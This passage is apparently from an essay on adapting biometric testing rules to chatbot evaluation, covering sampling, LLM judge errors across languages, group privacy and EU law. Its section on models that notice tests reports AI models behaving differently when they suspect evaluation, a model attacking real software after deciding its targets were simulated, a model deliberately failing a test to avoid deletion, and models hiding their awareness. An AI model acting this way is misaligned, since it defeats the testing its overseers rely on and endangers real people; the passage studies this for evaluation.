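| Failure rate, all scored conversations | 3.0% (2.5–3.4%) | 0.5% (0.2–0.8%) |
| Failure rate, everyone recruited | 4.9% (4.0–5.9%) | Not applicable |
| Worst group | 150 people writing in a second language: 7.3% (5.3–9.3%) | 100 users described as isolated: 1.7% (0.5–2.9%) |
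| Mean over the worst-served 5% | 25% with split data, 30% without | 7% with split data, 10% without |
| Users above the limit | 5% (4–6%) had three or more failures | 4% (2–6%) had at least one failure |
| Same question asked ten times | At least one failure on 9 of 100 questions (5–16%) | At least one failure on 2 of 100 questions (1–7%) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. For results about users, these should be calculated by resampling by person. The developer should set the limits before the test. The limit here is stricter for alignment because encouraging something dangerous even once may be enough to hurt somebody.

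Refusals count differently in the two columns because a refusal cannot encourage anyone to stop a medicine, but it also does not answer their question. A developer could improve the alignment result by making the chatbot refuse more often, but the capability result would get worse. Some tests leave such cases out, as *K-Bench* does with ratings of "not applicable", which is reasonable if the rating item does not apply. *InclusionMed* counts runs that time out or remain invalid after retries as failures in two of its tests. Whether a developer excludes these cases or counts them as failures, readers need to know how many there were to work out the result under the other rule.

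## Which biometric test rules carry over to AI evaluation

Biometric testers wrote their rules for machines that compare two samples and answer yes or no. Whether the rules suit a chatbot depends on six premises, all of which hold fairly well for a face recognition gate:

1. Failures attach to people, so a tester should sample people.
2. The tester can name the people the system is for.
3. The tester can tell when the system has made an error.
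4. The system behaves the same way in a test as in use.
5. The system in use is the one the tester tested.
6. The tester may find out who belongs to which group, lawfully and without imposing too much on them.

If one premise fails, only the rules that rely on it need to change.

### People and wording

A worn fingertip stays worn from one visit to the next, but a chatbot can fail someone once and help them the next time because they phrased the question differently. Gourabathina and colleagues found that typing errors or extra spaces changed the medical advice a patient got. If wording causes the failures, sampling wordings might seem better than sampling people.

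But someone who writes in Nigerian English or makes many typing errors will usually do so in the next message too, so the same people still repeatedly experience failures caused by wording. If wording varies as much within one person as between people, sampling people does little harm, because Mansfield and Wayman's formula then gives almost the same standard error as for independent attempts.

That formula does lack a term for the questions. Everyone at a gate does the same task, while some questions to a chatbot are much harder than others. If n people each ask the same k questions once, the variance of the measured failure rate is:

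V = P/n + Q/k + R/(nk)

P is the variance of failure rates between people, Q is the variance between questions, and R is the variance that remains.

Suppose a chatbot fails 10% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between people and 10 points between questions. If 200 people ask the same 20 questions, the standard error is 2.3 points, nearly all of it from the choice of questions. Recruiting 2,000 people instead of 200 would only reduce it to 2.2 points. If each of the 200 people instead asked 20 typical questions of their own, the standard error would be 0.6 points.

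Letting people choose their own questions makes groups harder to compare, because one group may ask harder questions. As a compromise, evaluators can give everyone the same goal, such as finding out whether two medicines are safe together, and let each person write their own message.

### Naming the population

Testers of a passport gate can sample travellers, but a general chatbot has no obvious population to sample because anyone who can type can use it for any subject.

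The developer can still name a population for each claim it makes. Apple says the chance of a stranger unlocking someone's phone with Face ID is about one in a million. Grother quotes the company's warning that the chance is higher for twins, for siblings who look alike and for children under 13. A chatbot developer could likewise claim a failure rate for adults in Britain who ask in English whether they should see a doctor about a symptom, and list the people the figure does not cover.

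A developer might make claims only about people who are easy to serve. To show how much this leaves out, it could publish the share of real conversations that fall within a tested population. If that share is 30%, the tests do not cover the other 70%.

Translating an American test is not enough to cover speakers of another language. *TukaBench* (2026) measures how often models comply with harmful requests in English and seven African languages. One set of requests is a direct translation, and another replaces Western names, institutions and situations with African ones.

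| Model | Complied, direct translation | Complied, adapted requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.5% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.6% | 10.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.1% | 8.2% |

The content of the requests mattered as well as the language, since GPT-4o's rate rose from 3% to 23% in English alone. These rates depend on GPT-4.1's grading of the replies, which was less reliable in some languages than in others.

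### Judges that make mistakes

A biometric tester usually knows who gave each sample, so checking the system's answer is easy, but the records still contain mistakes. Grother lists people recorded under two identities as a cause of apparent false matches in a police database. When real false matches are one in a million, a few such records can distort the result.

AI testers have a much bigger problem because each answer has to be evaluated for quality, increasingly by a language model known as a judge. In *TukaBench*, three native speakers of each of six African languages checked 250 replies per language. The judge agreed with the speakers' majority 80% of the time in Swahili but less than 60% in Yoruba and Igbo.

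A judge that makes more mistakes for one group can create a false gap in scores or hide a real one. In the made-up example below, the same judge marks replies in English and in two other languages.

| Language | True failure rate | Failures the judge catches | Good replies it wrongly fails | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5% | 90% | 2% | 6.4% |
| Language A | 5% | 60% | 10% | 12.5% |
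| Language B | 10% | 40% | 1% | 4.9% |

Language A appears to get twice as many failures as English, although the true rates are equal. Language B appears to do better than English, although its true rate is twice as high. If the tester knows the judge's error rates in each language, a formula recovers the true rate:

True rate = (measured rate − share of good replies failed) ÷ (share of failures caught − share of good replies failed)

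For language A, the corrected failure rate is (12.5 − 10) ÷ (60 − 10), or 5%. But the tester has to estimate the judge's error rates from replies that people have checked. With 250 good replies checked, the 10% would have a margin of error of about 4 points. That would give the corrected failure rate a margin of about 7 points, which is larger than the rate itself. For rare failures in a small group, it may be simpler to have people mark all the replies.

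The choice of labels also affects the results. The judge for *TukaBench* could mark a reply as harmful, as a refusal, or as neither, which usually meant that the model had misunderstood the prompt. On average, the share of harmful replies was almost the same in English (15.8%) and the African languages (17.2%), but the share marked as neither rose from 6.1% to 20.1%. With only two labels, harmful and safe, the judge would have counted most of these misunderstandings as safe.

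An LLM judge can do well overall but badly on one type of case. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave one judge pairs of answers from a benchmark that labels one of each pair as better. Under strict marking instructions, the judge chose the answer labelled better in 80% of 970 comparisons, enough to pass the researchers' overall test. But it chose that answer in only 38% of comparisons about following precise instructions, against 88% of the rest. Some of the misses were probably ties, which the marking instructions allowed but the researchers counted as misses.

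They also recommend showing a judge the same answer twice, since any preference between identical answers must be an error. Another of their judges gave 34% of its verdicts in a format the scoring program did not accept, the equivalent of a biometric failure to acquire, so they reported no accuracy for it.

Better models make more consistent judges, but even strong ones change some verdicts when the order of two answers is swapped. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges on pairs of answers. The weakest changed 32% of its verdicts after the swap, and a much stronger one changed 15%. The problem can be worse in Swahili, where a small older model in *BabelJudge* (2026) gave the same verdict in both orders only 48% of the time.

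Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 94% of the time. If the judges' correctness is correlated at 0.5, the vote is right only about 82% of the time under the statistical model in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. In that paper, mixing models from different developers did not by itself make the errors independent.

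Testers rarely check any of this for less common languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found 650 papers that mention LLM judges. Only 33 of those papers used them to evaluate answers in multilingual settings or in languages with little training text, and most of the 33 relied on a single judge.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that LLM judges agreed fairly well on visible features, such as whether a reply to a violent request was a refusal, but poorly on cultural sensitivity. A tester could therefore use a model to count refusals and ask people from the group concerned to score the rest.

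### Models that notice the test

A face recognition algorithm gives a pair of photographs the same score whether they come from NIST or from an airport, but a language model may behave differently if something in the conversation suggests a test.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, warns that AI systems are becoming harder to oversee. In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news story about the report (凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

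Test awareness could invalidate the rule of 3, by which 300 conversations without a failure show that the failure rate is at most 1%. Suppose the model never fails when it considers that it might be in a test. With a 96% awareness rate, only 12 of the 300 conversations would show how it behaves otherwise, and 12 conversations without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%.

That is the worst case, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it. A model that also considers this in 96% of real conversations would behave well in those too. The tester therefore needs to know how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use, and how much the suspicion changes its behaviour.

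Some evidence suggests that telling a model it is being tested changes its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The line cut the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the share barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative and tried only this one change to the prompt because such measurements are expensive.

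Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity in transcripts from its own audits. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43% of the transcripts this activity linked awareness of a test to a specific choice by the model, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

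Awareness of being tested can make a model behave worse. In July 2026 Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during an AISI test of its hacking skills. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in simulation. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Bad behaviour in a test remains strong evidence of a problem, but the rule of 3 overstates how strongly good behaviour indicates safety.

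Searching the model's written reasoning for suspicion that it is being evaluated may miss many cases. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* quotes AISI's results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

More realistic tests reduce the problem of models suspecting that they are being tested. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company, in which models considered this possibility much less often than in an existing test framework.

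When testers compare groups, a simulated user with an exaggerated accent or illness may look more like a test than an ordinary simulated user does. If the model then behaves more carefully, the test will hide a performance gap that real users would experience. Testers should report how often the model detects that it is being tested, separately for each group.

Capability tests are less affected by a model suspecting that it is being tested, since this suspicion normally gives it no reason to give a Hausa speaker a better answer. IAPS describes a model that worked out the right answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, but this matters mainly when a high score would have bad consequences for the model.

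### Systems that keep changing

A chatbot can change within days, as ChatGPT did when OpenAI released and then withdrew an excessively flattering update. Outside testers may not notice a change. Usami and colleagues could check the name of a model they used through a company's servers, but not whether the model itself had changed. The models Grok-3 and Grok-4 went out of service while the researchers were still working on *TukaBench*.

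Biometric systems change too, so NIST keeps testing them. Grother describes the tests as regular, free and open to developers worldwide, with photographs that NIST keeps private. Rank One Computing has submitted algorithms from 2017 to 2026, so buyers can follow its progress. But a good result for the newest algorithm does not help a buyer who still runs an old one, and Grother warns operators to update.

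A chatbot's test results should list the model version, the developer's standing instructions, and any tools or memory the chatbot can use. The developer should repeat the test when any of these changes. It must also keep the same judge or have the new judge mark the old answers again. Otherwise, a change of judge can look like a change in the chatbot.

Testing both versions of a chatbot on the same people's messages reduces the number of people needed to detect a change. Suppose an update fixes the chatbot's answers for 10 of 1,000 people and spoils them for 30 others, raising the failure rate from 5% to 7%. The standard error of the change is 0.6 points, so the two-point rise is clear. With 1,000 new people for the second test, the standard error would be 1.1 points, and the rise could be due to chance. Testers must keep the messages private, as NIST does with its photographs, or developers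 may tune their models to them.

### Permission to measure groups

Mansfield and Wayman left privacy rules and user acceptance out of their guide, though they acknowledged that these might matter more than technical performance. Labeling users by group raises both issues. European data protection law gives special protection to information about health, ethnic origin and religion, which are among the traits a tester most needs to know. A developer could infer these traits from conversations, but would then be building a record, based partly on guesses, of who is ill or belongs to a minority.

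It is safer to recruit people who agree to give their details to an independent tester, who passes only totals to the developer. Even totals can identify people in a very small group. Hiding the results of every group with fewer than ten people solves this, but removes the people the test was meant to find. The tester can instead combine several small groups, or describe the failures without saying who experienced them.

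Testing also demands more of each person in a small group. Treacher Collins syndrome, which affects the bones of the face, occurs in roughly one person in 50,000, or about 1,400 people in Britain. Under the rule of 30, measuring a 1% failure rate with one attempt per person would take 3,000 people with the syndrome, so the test can't be run in Britain. Asking the same few people to take part in every company's trial would also be unfair.

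Running a shared test once for many products would reduce the burden on the people tested. So would using measures that need no labels, such as the failure rate of the worst-served 5% of users, and then asking only those users about themselves. Being tested can also be unpleasant, since it may repeat an experience people already dread.

### Biometrics' record on its own rules

Testers were slow to apply good rules. NIST's large study of errors by sex, age and place of birth appeared in 2019, 17 years after the 2002 guide. The international standard for such comparisons followed in 2024. NIST now publishes results by group for each algorithm, but it has no separate groups for people with scars, birthmarks or facial paralysis.

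People with facial differences often have trouble with face recognition. Face Equality International's *Facial Recognition and the Facial Difference Community* reports a 2024 survey of 60 people with a wide range of facial differences. Its percentages cover only the respondents who had tried each technology.

| Technology | Worked every time | Never worked |
|---|---|---|
| Passport e-gates | 27% | 12% |
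| Banking and similar secure apps | 21% | 14% |
| Apps that sort photographs by person | 25% | 4% |
| Unlocking a phone | 19% | 8% |

The survey is good evidence that some people cannot use these systems at all, but its figures are not reliable estimates for everybody with a facial difference. The charity recruited through social media and partner groups, which may have attracted people with bad experiences. The 12% figure represents at most seven people. The survey also had no comparison group, which matters because e-gates sometimes fail for other travellers too.

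Many of the failures happened before any comparison of faces, so a test on stored passport photographs would not count the people affected. One respondent could not set up a bank account because an app did not recognize them as human. Another could not complete a background check for a job because identity apps did not recognize their face as real. A photo booth prompted someone with a permanently swollen eye to open their eyes.

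Face Equality International suggests that checks that the user is a live person, which may ask them to blink, could be a particular problem for people whose faces move differently, but its data are not enough to confirm or rule this out. About 88% of respondents would choose a phone or other product that had passed tests with people like them, so there is demand for such tests.

Errors also occur after the algorithm has finished. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, from the Federation of American Scientists, counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States tied to face recognition by March 2026, mostly of people who were not white. Grother explains that in police investigations, software commonly returns a fixed number of candidates, however low their scores. If the suspect is not in the database, every candidate is the wrong person, and only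 the officer who reviews the list can prevent a mistake. The algorithm's published error rate doesn't measure how well officers do this. Similarly, a chatbot's error rate doesn't measure how many users will notice a wrong answer.

### What laws and official guidance require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to state the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe performance for the specific groups of people on whom the system is meant to be used. The technical documentation must give the accuracy for those groups. These duties do not apply yet.

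The Act also lets developers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do this only if other data would not be good enough, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. This exception removes part of the legal objection to group labels but does not require anyone to recruit people with rare conditions.

A system that only confirms a person's claimed identity is generally not high-risk under the Act, which leaves out most of the phones, banking apps and e-gates in the facial difference survey. The separate rules for general-purpose models do not require developers to report accuracy by group, so a chatbot developer has to report it only if the product has a high-risk use.

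The Act does not specify which groups to test, how many people to recruit or which measures to use. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting standards to fill in such details, including one on bias, prEN 18283. A company that follows an officially accepted standard can presume that it complies with the corresponding duty, so the measures chosen in these drafts could have a large effect.

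American guidance is weaker, and NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. It calls for tests with people to represent the relevant population, but makes it optional to break down accuracy measurements for different parts of the data. Grother also reads the framework as requiring documentation of the impact of all possible errors, which would include errors that affect few people.

### Sorting the rules

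| Biometric rule | Carries over? | Use in AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Count everyone who tried, and log every attempt | Unchanged | Include people who gave up and answers that never arrived |
| Fix groups and exclusions before the test | Unchanged | The same applies to the judge's marking instructions |
| Recruit more people from small groups, then weight the results | Unchanged | Useful whenever one question can identify the group |
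| Calculate uncertainty by person | Unchanged | It does little harm even if failures turn out not to depend on the person |
| Test every group at the settings in use | Unchanged | Use the same model version and standing instructions as the product |
| Define the target population | With changes | Define one for each claim, and state the share of real use it covers |
| Decide the size of the test from the number of people | With changes | Allow for the choice of questions as well |
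| Mark answers against the known truth | With changes | Measure the judge's errors separately for each group |
| Count a missing answer as a failure | With changes | Count a refusal as a failure only if the user needed an answer |
| Avoid artificial samples | With changes | Search with simulated users and confirm with people, unless the test could hurt them |
| Treat a clean test as evidence of a low failure rate | With changes | Rely on it for capability, but for alignment first check how the model behaves when it suspects a test |
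| Retest regularly | With changes | Retest whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change |
| Compare everyone with everyone | No | Each conversation needs new messages from a user |
| Trade one error rate against another with a threshold | No | A chatbot's answer has no single score to set a threshold on |

A biometric tester can get millions of comparisons by pairing up a few thousand people. A chatbot tester who wants more conversations has to ask people for more of their time or simulate users, so measuring very rare failures takes far more work.

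The threshold rule still applies to parts of a chatbot. A filter for dangerous requests often scores each message, and a stricter threshold blocks more dangerous requests but also more legitimate ones. A developer can plot missed dangerous requests against blocked legitimate ones for each group, as NIST does with face recognition errors. The rest of the chatbot has no threshold to adjust, so reducing its errors for one group usually means changing the model or its instructions and then testing every group again.
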